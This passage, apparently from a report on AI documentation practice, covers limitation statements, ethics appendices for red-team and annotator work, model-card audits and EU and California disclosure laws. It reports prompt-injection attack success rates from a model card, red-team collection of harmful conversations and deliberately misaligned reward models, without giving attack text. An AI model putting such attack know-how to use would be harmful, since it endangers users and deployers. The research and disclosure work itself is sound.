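Anthropic had an earlier model, Mythos 5, compare a draft of the alignment chapter with internal discussions, and published its review, which found the draft accurate but noted that the list of blind spots left out some gaps staff had identified. It is odd to rely on one Claude model to review a report about another, particularly as Mythos 5 also served as the audit's judge, but readers can at least tell from the review that the list is incomplete.

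### Competitors, litigants and attackers

Developers have reasons to describe limitations vaguely, because competitors, litigants and attackers could use specific admissions against a company. Smith and colleagues describe a similar fear among researchers, who worry that reviewers will reject a paper if it admits too much.

Competitors could learn from a detailed account of what went wrong in training. Cotra, who works at the evaluation organisation METR, sees this as a benefit, because companies find it socially and legally difficult to share safety methods in private. They learn mostly from one another's public documents, which are rarely detailed enough. This argument is persuasive for safety methods but less so for trade secrets, and Cotra accepts that some redactions are necessary. METR described its methods in a report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face but withheld its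 prompts and code. A limitation statement seldom needs to include such secrets. For example, the invented company can report a 5% failure rate without revealing how it trained the model.

The risk of lawsuits is harder to address. If a patient dies after bad advice about an overdose, the published 5% would prove that the company knew of the danger, but also that it had warned the hospital and recommended a filter. A company that measured the 5% and published only "may produce harmful content" could have to explain that choice in court if its test results came out. The vague sentence is safest for a company that never ran the test. This creates a troubling incentive not to test, which better wording can't remove.

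To avoid helping attackers, a developer can report how large a weakness is without explaining how to exploit it. The Fable 5.1 card reports tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In coding tasks, a specially trained attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against the product without an extra layer of detection, and in 12.80% with it. Customers can learn from this that they should keep the detection on but not trust it completely, and the card doesn't include the text of any attack.

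Developers can also use secrecy as an excuse to omit things that are merely embarrassing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 has redactions, but it also has a section on their scope. If a model card had a similar short note stating what the developer withheld and whether the reason was security, commercial secrecy or a contract, the hospital could ask for the missing details under a confidentiality agreement.

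## Ethics appendices

An ethics appendix is the part of a paper or release where the developer covers consent, pay, ethical review, risks to people and the reasons for publishing. It can be a separate appendix, a completed checklist or a set of answers within a datasheet. The hospital can use the appendix to learn things it couldn't find out by testing a chat model for unsafe advice, such as how the company treated its contractors and whether the company considered who might get hurt before it published its work.

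Suppose the invented company also wants to publish 3,000 conversations in which ten of its contractors tried to make the chat model encourage self-harm. Safety researchers could learn a lot from these conversations. But the contractors spent weeks writing about suicide, some of the conversations may mention real people, and anyone could use the data to train a cruel chatbot.

### Whether annotators are research subjects

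The oldest questions in an ethics appendix come from medicine and psychology. In the US, before research on people starts, an institutional review board (IRB) weighs the risks to participants and checks how the researchers will obtain consent. In 1974, Congress required such boards for much federally funded research, after the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

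Machine learning researchers adopted these practices late. According to *Human participants in AI research* (2023), roughly 9% of papers at the major AI conferences AAAI and NeurIPS collected data from people between 2021 and 2023, but ethical guidance from psychology and neighbouring fields had "evidently not reached AI researchers".

It isn't always clear whether an annotator is a research subject or a worker. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) used annotators to judge whether rewritten policies were equivalent to each other and whether test questions were clear. The paper answers "N/A" to a question about ethics boards, explaining that the annotators were not human subjects, that the study collected no sensitive data about them, and that such work fell below the institution's threshold for review.

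This position is fair when annotators are checking whether two texts mean the same thing, but weaker for preference data, where the developer wants to collect the annotators' own opinions. Writing about self-harm could distress the ten contractors whatever their formal status, so the position hardly matters in their case.

A developer should report whether anyone reviewed the project, what the reviewers decided and, if there was no review, who decided against one. "Approved after we limited conversations to two hours a day" is more informative than "approved". Many companies have no formal review board. In that case, the NeurIPS Code of Ethics accepts an equivalent informal process, such as review by peers or an internal committee.

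### From impact statements to checklists

In 2020, NeurIPS began to require authors to describe the broader impact of their work, both good and bad, including harm to people outside the study. The forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* quotes the new rule. The conference could also reject a paper on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality.

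Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, slightly shorter than the 191-word example NeurIPS had provided. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, with the share ranging from 25% in theory to 1% in work on the social aspects of machine learning.

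Some authors thought hard about possible harms, but they had little incentive to. NeurIPS had made clear that it wouldn't reject a paper solely because of its broader impact statement. In a survey reported in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020), more than 75% of researchers who had submitted papers believed the statements didn't count, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would assess them.

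NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist in 2021. Ashurst and colleagues recount that the organisers had found that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom over where to discuss these questions.

### What reviewers enforce

ACL Rolling Review, the peer-review system shared by the main NLP conferences, maintains the ACL checklist. The table compares that checklist with two sets of NeurIPS requirements. Desk rejection means that a paper is rejected before full review.

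| Requirement | Ethical questions it covers | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS paper checklist | Instructions to participants, pay, risks to them, ethics board approval, harm to society | Desk rejection if the checklist is missing; an honest "no" is usually acceptable |
| ACL Responsible NLP Checklist | All of these, plus consent, annotator demographics, personal data and offensive content | Desk rejection for systematically missing or misleading answers; a justified "no" is acceptable |
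| NeurIPS metadata for datasets, 2026 | Biases, limitations, intended use, personal information, social impact | Desk rejection for a missing file; possible desk rejection for placeholder text |

These rules ensure that authors write something, but conferences depend mostly on reviewers to judge what they write. Reviewers can ask for a separate ethics review. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The conference accepted eight of these on condition that their authors made changes, and rejected one on ethical grounds.

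Chance partly determined which papers were flagged. In an experiment, two committees independently reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, with only three in common, which is slightly more than the 0.6 or so expected by chance. Ethics reviewers also disagreed with each other. Based on the percentages that Bengio and colleagues give, in about 26% of the papers with two ethics reviews, only one of the reviewers saw an ethical issue.

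NeurIPS (2022) reported that at least 103 of the 419 flagged papers in its main track had no apparent ethical issue. The organisers also had to search for keywords such as "surveillance" to find some of the problematic papers. As of 2026, the ethics reviewers only advise, and the main programme committee makes the decisions, rejecting papers for gross violations in rare cases (NeurIPS, 2026).

In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) complain that reviewers give no justification for a "huge majority" of ethics flags. They ask reviewers not to request an ethics review just because a paper uses human annotators or lacks an ethics section, which is optional. But potentially traumatising material may justify a full review, so the self-harm conversations would be a good candidate.

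Completed checklists have appeared as appendices to accepted papers since EMNLP 2025 (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025), so readers can now do some of this checking themselves. This seems a sensible change, because the checklist had no clear immediate effect on how fully researchers described their annotators when only reviewers could see the answers.

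### The 2026 rules for dataset papers

In 2026, the NeurIPS track for datasets and evaluations began to require information about responsible use in each dataset's Croissant file, a machine-readable description (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). A program checks that the required fields are present, and reviewers then judge whether the answers are adequate.

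The NeurIPS hosting guidelines list 20 such fields. Several would help users of preference data, including annotator demographics, the number of annotations per item and any AI tools that did the labelling. But no field is specifically for consent, pay, ethical review or the welfare of annotators, so the invented company could complete all 20 without mentioning how weeks of writing about suicide affected its contractors. It would have to cover that in the paper or its checklist.

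The NeurIPS track also requires that reviewers can get the data without asking the authors personally, and that accepted datasets are public by the deadline for final papers. In rare cases, the reviewer guidelines allow an exception for gated access, where people must meet set conditions before they can download the data. Authors need an ethical or public-interest reason for the restriction and an established process for approving requests.

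### What an alignment release should report

Consent to do the work isn't the same as consent to publication. The ten contractors may have agreed to help make a chat model safer without expecting strangers to read what they wrote. The company should quote the wording the contractors agreed to and explain how they can withdraw. It should also tell them that withdrawal after publication can only affect future versions, because other people will already have copies.

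Standards for pay differ. Under the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, crowdworkers must earn at least the minimum wage of the region where they work. The checklist guidelines reproduced in *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026) use the minimum wage of the data collector's country. If the invented company is American, the checklist sets a much higher minimum for its contractors in the Philippines than the Code does. The contractors' $18 an hour would satisfy both rules, but a minimum wage is a weak test of fairness for work this unpleasant. ACL Rolling Review has authors explain how they set the wage and why it was fair given where the annotators live, and that explanation is worth including in any release.

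The company should describe the warnings it gave contractors, whether they could skip a topic without losing money, what support they had, and whether any stopped because of distress. If the company removed personal data from the conversations, it should report what it searched for, how it searched, and how many mistakes it found in a sample.

Developers tend to think about harm from publication mainly in terms of misuse. ACL Rolling Review distinguishes misuse from harm that occurs when a technology works as intended, and from harm that occurs when it gives the wrong result. All three could follow from the self-harm conversations:

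- Somebody trains a chatbot to encourage self-harm.
- A school trains an accurate classifier on them and uses it to read pupils' private messages.
- A helpline's filter mistakes a caller's plea for help for an attack and blocks it.

### How Anthropic protected its red-team workers

The appendices to Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming paper remain a useful example, partly because they're detailed enough to criticise. Ganguli and colleagues hired 324 crowdworkers, 307 through MTurk and 17 through Upwork, to provoke Anthropic's models into saying harmful things. Upwork contractors then reviewed a sample of the conversations, which meant reading harmful text that other people had written.

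Before designing these tasks, the researchers interviewed people who had worked on the safety of content moderators at large technology companies. On their advice, they took several precautions:

- The instructions described the kinds of content that workers might encounter.
- Attackers chose their own topics and could avoid any they found upsetting.
- Reviewers saw a preview of each conversation and could skip it.
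- Workers received suggestions for breaks, walks and limits on their time.
- Reviewers earned an hourly rate, with no quota to meet.
- Reviewers shared a Slack channel with one another and the research team.

The reviewers had better protection than most of the attackers. Anthropic paid MTurk workers for each set of five conversations, although the experts had recommended paying for time, and only the Upwork group had the Slack channel. The researchers' reason was that they thought reviewing was potentially the riskier task, and they gave it to people they knew better. Paying per set also harmed the data, because it encouraged some attackers to churn out insults from a template.

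Anthropic also asked the reviewers to rate their feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). It received 49 responses from a pool of 15 people. The average rating was 0.31 for "upset" and 1.73 for "attentive", and some reviewers wrote that they enjoyed the work.

These results are encouraging, but an average can hide one person's distress. The average for "upset" would still be 0.31 if one reviewer had answered 4 three times and 3 once, and everyone else had always answered 0. The researchers also sent out the survey by hand, so responses came in sporadically. Someone who found the work unbearable might have left before answering. Publishing the highest scores and the number of people who quit would have been more useful.

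The datasheet overstates the survey's scope. Ganguli and colleagues cite the survey as an assessment of the impact on the creators of each record when answering a question about the dataset's effect on the people in it, but the survey covered the reviewers, who added ratings and tags. The paper has no equivalent survey of the 324 people who wrote the attacks.

According to the datasheet, Anthropic told the attackers that it might release their conversations without attribution, and warned them not to include personal information about themselves. The answer about withdrawing consent lists ways to contact the research team, but it is unclear whether a worker who changed their mind could have had a conversation removed. The ethical review was informal and internal. Ganguli and colleagues describe what it involved, including a literature review and consultations with experts, but not who had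 the authority to stop the project.

### Personal data in the attacks

Anthropic found a cluster of 916 attacks that tried to extract personal information, such as somebody's home address. Before publication, the researchers used a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, to find and remove street addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and similar details. They checked a sample by hand and found that the model had invented some of the details, but they removed every match because they could not verify others.

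The paper includes the full pattern, so other people can see what it would miss. A pattern can catch a phone number, but not a sentence about the only dentist in a small village. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that some personal information may remain, but elsewhere in the datasheet they answer "No" when asked whether anyone could identify individuals from the data. "We don't know of any case" would have been a more accurate answer.

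The workers could also be at some risk, because the worker ID numbers link all of one person's conversations. The most active workers wrote about 620 attacks each. If one of them accidentally revealed their town in one conversation and their job in another, a reader could connect the two.

### The decision to publish

Ganguli and colleagues list five arguments for publishing the attacks and five against. In favour, they argue that openness would help the field learn about failures faster and that the data could be used to build safety classifiers. Few researchers could afford to collect the data themselves, since the crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000. An earlier and much smaller dataset of this kind had also proved useful.

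They note that publishing the attacks could help someone train a harmful model, upset readers, expose any remaining personal information, and reveal weaknesses in deployed systems to attackers. They also worry that people could pick out the nastiest examples to give Anthropic bad publicity. This concern is about the company's interests rather than harm to others, but it's good that they admitted it, since readers can then judge how much it influenced them.

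The concern that someone might train a harmful model was realistic. In June 2022, two months before Anthropic released the data, an independent researcher trained a model called GPT-4chan on posts from a notoriously racist and sexist message board, and later deployed it. This could be a reason for caution, or evidence that people who want a toxic chatbot already have plenty of material. I find the second reading more convincing for ordinary insults, but it wouldn't justify publishing detailed instructions for a weapon.

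Anthropic consulted academics and representatives of three companies that deployed language models, who generally favoured release. Even so, Ganguli and colleagues write that they made the decision "in a vacuum" and would have preferred a neutral forum. Another weakness is that they compare only full publication with no publication, and never discuss limiting access to researchers who apply. They also have no plan for changing course, since Anthropic hosts the data but doesn't maintain it. Given how many downloads Obi and colleagues counted for the preference data in the same repository, Anthropic probably couldn't have recalled the attacks.

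On the whole, I think Anthropic was right to publish. Chehbouni and colleagues and many others have since found flaws that Anthropic had not reported in data from the same repository, and they could do so only because the data was public.

### Warnings, gated access and marker strings

A developer with hazardous material has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. One is to put a marker string, a unique sequence of characters, in the data. Other developers can then search their training text for the string and leave out any document that contains it.

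| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Content warning | Upsetting readers who didn't expect the material | Does nothing to stop misuse |
| Gated access | Casual misuse; it can also give the developer a list of users to contact about corrections | One approved user can leak the data, and honest researchers have to wait |
| Marker string | Training on the data by accident | Works only if developers search for it, and anyone can delete it |
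| Withholding the worst examples | Misuse of those examples | Outsiders can't check or study them |

Anthropic put the data on a public website and relied on warnings, a statement of permitted uses and the filter for personal information. Expectations for some kinds of data have since become stricter. In its 2026 reviewer guidelines, NeurIPS gives the example of a dataset for testing child-safety safeguards that seems to lack suitable gated access. Under the guidelines, a reviewer who doesn't know the best practice in that field should refer the paper for ethics review.

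For the self-harm conversations, the invented company should probably use the first three safeguards together. It should put the marker string in every record, because a string that appears only in the dataset's description is lost when someone copies the records into another dataset. Even then the string can be lost, as with marker strings in training data generally, because a researcher who wants to train a classifier on the conversations has to remove it first and may then share the cleaned copy.

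Deliberately misaligned models need different precautions. The harmful reward models in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* preferred bad advice in most test pairs but scored well on a general benchmark. If a researcher published such models, a marker string in the training data would not help people who downloaded only the weights. The greatest danger might be that an unsuspecting user would see the good benchmark score and use the model to judge medical answers. A name such as "harmful-advice-research-only" would help more than a warning halfway down the card, because the name usually stays with the file when somebody copies it. Gated access would also help, especially if users had to confirm that they had read the warning.

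### One appendix or questions throughout

Gebru and colleagues moved the datasheet's legal and ethical questions out of their own section and into the sections on each stage of work, because product teams were more likely to answer them there. They also replaced compliance questions with factual ones in response to a review by lawyers. A product team can easily report whether it notified the people in a dataset, but may be reluctant to declare that it obeyed the law.

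There is a good argument for spreading the ethics questions through the document instead of collecting them in a separate section at the end. An engineer describing how the company hired its contractors already has the contract at hand and can copy out the consent wording. A separate section is easy to leave to someone else or put off until the night before a deadline.

Readers may need the ethics discussion in separate sections. Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS 2021 weren't required to read whole papers, but Bengio and colleagues report that reviewers found it hard to assess the authors' reasoning without doing so, because the references in the checklist were not enough. Separate sections on limitations and negative impact made the job easier, though reviewers might still have to read the whole paper to catch every problem.

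Some ethical questions also don't fit naturally in a datasheet. Its distribution questions don't cover why the developer thinks publication is worth the risk or what alternatives it considered, so Ganguli and colleagues needed a separate appendix for that argument.

The evidence on both sides is thin. Gebru and colleagues observed product teams at two companies and give no figures, while Bengio and colleagues describe one year at one conference. Their observations are compatible because they concern the writers and the readers of the answers, respectively. The invented company could answer each question at the relevant stage of work, then collect the answers in a one-page appendix with its reasons for publishing the self-harm conversations. Whoever compiles that page should be free to send answers back. Someone comparing Anthropic's survey with its claim about the creators of the data, for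 instance, might have noticed that nobody had asked the attackers how they felt.

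## What developers disclose, by choice and by law

Anthropic's appendices on its red-team data are much more detailed than most documentation. A hospital looking for a chat model to download is more likely to find a page on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models and datasets, where developers decide how much to write.

For several years, researchers have been counting what those pages contain. The usual baseline is Liang and colleagues' 2024 study of 32,111 model cards. According to Chae and colleagues, the study revealed notable gaps in how developers described limitations and evaluation, probably the two subjects the hospital would look up first.

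### Three counts of what cards contain

Later audits found the same gaps but reported very different sizes for them. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) covered the 500 most downloaded models for sentiment analysis, which label a text as positive, negative or neutral. Four people compared every card by hand with the 39 fields in Hugging Face's template. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) rated 100 cards from a wider range of models on 11 topics, recording each topic as detailed, mentioned or absent.

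The largest audit is *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026). From almost three million public models, the researchers selected the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They used a program to turn each model's page into an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of the model's components, licence, data and documentation.

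The table gives the share of models with at least some information on each subject.

| Subject | 500 sentiment models, by hand | 100 mixed models | 97,940 models, by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 32% | No figure | 39% |
| Bias, risks or limitations | 4% | About 60% (bias) | 17% (limitations) |
| Safety evaluation | Not a field | About 65% | 10% |
| Intended use | 15% | No figure | 0% |
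| Uses to avoid | 1% | About 60% | Not a field |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of models and some from the rules for counting. Mamirov and colleagues counted a passing mention as present, and found that developers often treated safety and bias superficially. The software almost certainly caused the 0% for intended use, since people who read a much smaller group of cards found some information on it in 15% of them. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how their program extracts information may affect which fields appear.

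The audits agree more closely on what developers are most likely to leave out. In the sentiment study, 41% of cards gave at least some training settings, but only 4% covered bias, risks and limitations. More than 90% of the mixed cards described the model's architecture. Developers who document one aspect of a model also tend to document others. In the software audit, they reported technical limitations for 49% of models with both a declared dataset and a linked paper, compared with 7% of models with neither.

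Even a reader who finds the right information may struggle to compare it across models. The 100 mixed cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about use and eight for the licence.

### The 500 most downloaded open-weight models

In January 2026, Chae and colleagues surveyed the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face.

| What they looked for | Models | Share |
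|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

Almost every popular model therefore has a card, but only about a fifth of them point to a use policy. The share would be 40.4% if Chae and colleagues had counted the policy that Alibaba publishes separately, because its Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample. The lower figure better reflects what the hospital would learn from a model's page.

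The developer's identity was a good predictor of what a card contains. Meta's and Google's cards had more safety vocabulary than Qwen's, and cards from the same company had similar wording. The hospital could therefore guess much of what a new card would say from the developer's previous ones.

### How a thorough card can score zero

Chae and colleagues measured safety information by searching the cards for keywords in 12 categories, based on a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The most common categories were information security, matched for 288 models, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, matched for 256.

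The word "capabilities" counts towards both cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, so a developer who advertises a model's "strong coding capabilities" appears to have addressed both risks. Any word beginning with "environment" counts towards environmental impact, so instructions for setting up a Python environment would count too.

The search can also miss excellent documentation. The invented company's rewritten limitation statement about overdoses, for example, contains none of the keywords, so it would add nothing to the company's count. The counts may still reveal broad differences between developers, but not whether a particular card would help a reader.

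Completeness scores have different weaknesses, because they count fields that are filled in automatically or with placeholder text. The bills of materials averaged 54.3 out of 100, and none scored below 46.6. Every model received 20 points for required fields such as the file's format and serial number, which the program creates. Almost every file also had a description of the model, but Erfan and colleagues found that only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions (0.2%) contained anything beyond placeholder text.

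A documentation field can also be filled in incorrectly, and a completeness score would still count a wrong licence as complete. According to MIT's *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models*, an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets found that over 70% omitted some licensing information and about 50% had information containing errors.

Automation could make this worse. *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes cards from papers and repository pages, then fills gaps with information from the cards of similar models. In one example, it supplied a model's licence this way. Similar models often have similar licences, but the hospital's lawyers need to know what this developer permits, and they would be more likely to ask if the field were blank.

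### Dataset cards

The same paper includes a large study of dataset cards, which are more relevant to preference data than model cards are. In August 2025, the researchers collected 6,481 dataset cards and 123,013 model cards from Hugging Face. An AI model sorted each card's contents into standard fields and rated its confidence in each entry.

The completeness index is the average score across all fields. A missing field scores 0, an entry scores between 0.25 and 1 depending on the AI model's confidence, and a field that does not apply scores 1. So if the AI model wrongly marks privacy as not applicable to a collection of red-team conversations, the dataset gets full marks for privacy.

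Dataset cards were much more complete than model cards, mostly because developers described the contents, structure and collection of their data. Developers still covered privacy, legal and ethical questions, and limitations poorly.

The 1,389 datasets with crowdsourced annotation tended to have less complete cards. The rank correlation was −0.38, on a scale from −1 (one ranking reverses the other) to 1 (the rankings match perfectly), where 0 means they are unrelated. This was the strongest association the researchers reported for datasets, and it is the most important of their results for preference data. They suggest that crowdsourced projects are harder to coordinate and lack central oversight, but they did not test this explanation.

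The finding may exaggerate the problem, because every dataset in the study had a linked paper, and a developer may describe the crowdworkers there and keep the card short, roughly as Anthropic did with HH-RLHF. Still, someone who downloads a dataset may never open the paper, and papers often omit basic facts about annotators too.

### Whether popular models have better cards

Chae and colleagues found no meaningful link between a model's downloads and the number of safety keywords in its card. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. Zhang, Sattari and colleagues found that models with more complete cards tended to have more downloads (a correlation of 0.29) and likes (0.41). Kadasi and colleagues found a stronger relationship between full documentation and download rank among the sentiment models (0.62).

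Differences between the samples probably explain much of the conflict. Chae and colleagues looked only at the 500 most downloaded models on the whole site. The 500 sentiment models range from widely used to almost unused, since the top 100 account for more than 99.99% of all downloads in that category. Popularity and documentation could therefore be linked across the whole site even if the link doesn't show up among the most popular models.

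The teams also used different measures. One counted safety words, and the other two checked whether developers had filled in fields on many subjects. A developer may respond to popularity by adding installation instructions and benchmark results without writing more about safety.

Even with these positive correlations, many popular models can have poor cards. A correlation of 0.29 means that download rank accounts for only about 8% of the variation in completeness rank. The results also do not show whether popularity or a good card comes first. Good cards may attract users, a possibility Liang and colleagues tested in an experiment, or developers may improve a card once people start using the model.

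The hospital shouldn't treat popularity as evidence of quality either. Kadasi and colleagues found that downloads were only weakly related to how well the sentiment models performed. Their claim that 88% of developers overstated their models' performance goes further than their evidence, because they compared the published scores with new tests that may have used different data. Models often do worse on unfamiliar text even when the original score was accurate.

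### Ten questions about values and preference data

None of these audits examined in detail how developers collect preference judgements. Chalkidis did so for six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The survey, last updated in September 2025, put ten questions to the companies' papers, technical reports and system cards:

1. What objectives should the model follow?
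2. Who chose them?
3. Which objective takes priority when two conflict?
4. How do annotators give their judgements?
5. How did the developer hire, select and prepare them?
6. How did it choose the prompts?
7. Did it filter the judgements?
8. How many did it collect?
9. How did it use them in training?
10. Did it publish them?

Chalkidis graded each answer from 0 (no information) to 4 (meets the standards of open science). High-quality information was available only for GPT, Claude and Llama, and it came from early projects.

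| Developer | Early documents | Later documents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | InstructGPT (2022): about 40 contractors, their screening, instructions and priorities | GPT-4 (2023): a brief description of the comparisons, but nothing on who made them or which objective came first |
| Anthropic | HH-RLHF (2022): recruitment, demographics and about 160,000 published comparisons | Claude 2 (2023): some feedback in other languages, amount not given |
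| Meta | Llama 2 (2023): about 1.4 million comparisons, with separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety | Llama 4 (2025): a mixture of synthetic data and "human-generated data from our vendors" |
| Google | Gemini 1 (2023): raters compared responses, but no number of raters or comparisons | Gemini 1.5 (2024): broad aims for choosing prompts |
| Alibaba | Qwen 2 (2024): annotators ranked several responses, but nothing on who they were | Qwen 3 (2025): broad aims such as helpfulness, engagement and style |

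Of the five companies, only Anthropic published preference data from the model families in the survey. Chalkidis found no documentation for one release, Gemini 2.

The InstructGPT paper acknowledged that OpenAI's researchers had aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group of people, including themselves, and not with "human values" in general. Anthropic's early paper argued that researchers alone shouldn't make such choices. Later documents from both companies omit this discussion, and the documents for Llama, Gemma and Qwen never stated who chose the objectives.

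Some of the decline may be because companies hire fewer annotators and so have less to report about them. AI models now supply much of the feedback that people used to give, and Meta's Llama 3 paper states that most of its training data came from models. But recent documents from OpenAI and Anthropic do not explain whether or how the companies used human judgements, so readers can't tell whether they collected less human data or just stopped describing it.

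Chalkidis also suggests that companies may have had nothing new to report about their methods and now devote their documents to new capabilities and tests. Companies probably also want to keep some information secret. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* attributes a similar decline in information about training data to competition and a wish to avoid liability.

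One person assigned the grades, and the choice of companies affects the overall results. Chalkidis left out OLMo, whose developer publishes much more than the surveyed companies. The survey also excluded Mistral because its documents contained almost nothing meaningful about alignment. The results therefore describe five large companies rather than the whole industry.

### Two very different marks for xAI

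Mamirov and colleagues scored 50 models on everything their developers publish. A program searched the web for evidence, and three AI models voted on whether each item was detailed, mentioned or absent. The exercise cost less than $3. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. The largest gap was in reporting on tests for deception, where the models lost 148 of the 200 available points.

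In the latest edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, from December 2025, IBM came first with 95 points out of 100, and xAI tied for last with 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. Orr (2026) notes in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that training data, particularly how companies acquire it, is one of the most opaque subjects in the index.

The two marks for xAI are less contradictory than they look, because Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of their points to safety tests and critical risks and only 15% to data. A company can do well under this scheme by publishing many test results while revealing little about how it built the model. No item in the scheme covers who judged the model's responses, so a company could get full marks without mentioning its annotators.

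### What EU law requires

The law now requires some disclosure. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission began enforcing them a year later. A company that provides such a model must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build the model into their own products, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content.

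Companies can meet the documentation duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The code contains a Model Documentation Form, which Chae and colleagues say is meant to work like a model card. The form covers the model's capabilities, limitations and intended uses, and the origin and characteristics of its training data.

The form also covers the methods and resources used to annotate data. This is the closest EU law comes to requiring disclosure about the invented company's 60 contractors. But this information is meant for regulators, not for businesses that build on the model, so the hospital wouldn't normally see it.

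Many open-weight models are exempt from the documentation duties. To qualify, the developer must use a free and open-source licence and publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use. Chae and colleagues note that a model card can often supply that information, so a basic card may help a developer avoid the fuller form. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

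The exemption creates an awkward incentive to leave use restrictions out of a licence, because a developer who chooses Apache 2.0 can qualify, while one who adds a list of forbidden uses may not.

Companies that qualify for the exemption must still publish a training summary. On a plain reading, "content used for training" includes preference data, but a company can describe that data in broad terms without saying what kind of people judged it.

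Another reason most small aligned models are exempt is that their developers start from someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the extra training takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training an existing model on 20,000 preference pairs would take far less.

### What California law requires

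California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Orr describes the summary as covering twelve categories, including the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned it, and whether it contains personal, copyrighted or synthetic material.

This law covers smaller projects than the EU's because it treats fine-tuning as training and sets no minimum size. It would apply to the invented company's chat model if Californians could use it, even for free. Developers must disclose the types of labels in any labelled datasets. The company could answer "chosen and rejected", which describes nearly every preference dataset.

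California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, concerns only the largest models. Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenues above $500 million must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Any developer above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue, must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. A system card or equivalent document can serve as this report, and a company that released such a model without one would risk breaking the law.

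| Requirement | Annotators | Preference data | Small open-weight releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU documentation | Annotation methods, for regulators | Yes, as training data | Usually exempt |
| EU public summary | No | In broad terms | Only if the developer counts as a provider |
| AB 2013 | No | In broad terms, including types of labels | Yes, if available in California |
| SB 53 | No | No | No |

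All four requirements apply to developers of models or AI systems. A university that publishes a preference dataset without a model has no duties under them, even if hundreds of developers train models on the dataset.

### Orr's criticism of disclosure laws

Companies have so far answered the new requirements in very general language. OpenAI's disclosure under AB 2013, as Orr summarises it, lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes similar lists from Mistral and Google. Preference data presumably belongs under "human-labelled", but that phrase could equally describe labelled photographs.

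Orr borrows the term "transparency theater" for disclosures like these and argues that more detail of the same kind would not solve the problem. A list of contents shows what a developer used, but not why the developer chose it or who could have objected. People build datasets through trial, error and improvised decisions, then describe the result as if they had followed a plan. Orr had earlier studied this process through interviews with dataset creators for *The social construction of datasets* (2024), written with Crawford.

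The criticism applies to the invented company. It could report the 20,000 pairs, their language, labels and collection dates, and answer every question in AB 2013 truthfully. Readers would still not learn about the switch from caution to thoroughness or the reason for it. A manager might have found the early answers unhelpful, or a customer might have complained about too many refusals. The hospital would want to know which, because a customer who sells office software may have had no reason to worry about overdoses.

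Two earlier statements from Hugging Face offer a reply. *AI Data Transparency Remarks for NAIAC Panel* concedes that minimal information about data sources won't support full accountability, but argues that other forms of regulation can't work without it. For example, *Training Data Transparency in AI* points out that people can't ask a developer to remove their data from future versions unless they know that the developer has it. The same reasoning applies to annotation, since people won't know to ask for the annotators' instructions if a company's summary doesn't mention human judgements.

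The companies' behaviour also suggests that disclosure has some effect. xAI sued to block AB 2013, arguing that the law makes it reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. A federal court in California rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On* warns that a victory for xAI would threaten similar laws from Congress. However, xAI may worry less about the vague summaries that companies publish now than about a court or regulator demanding better ones.

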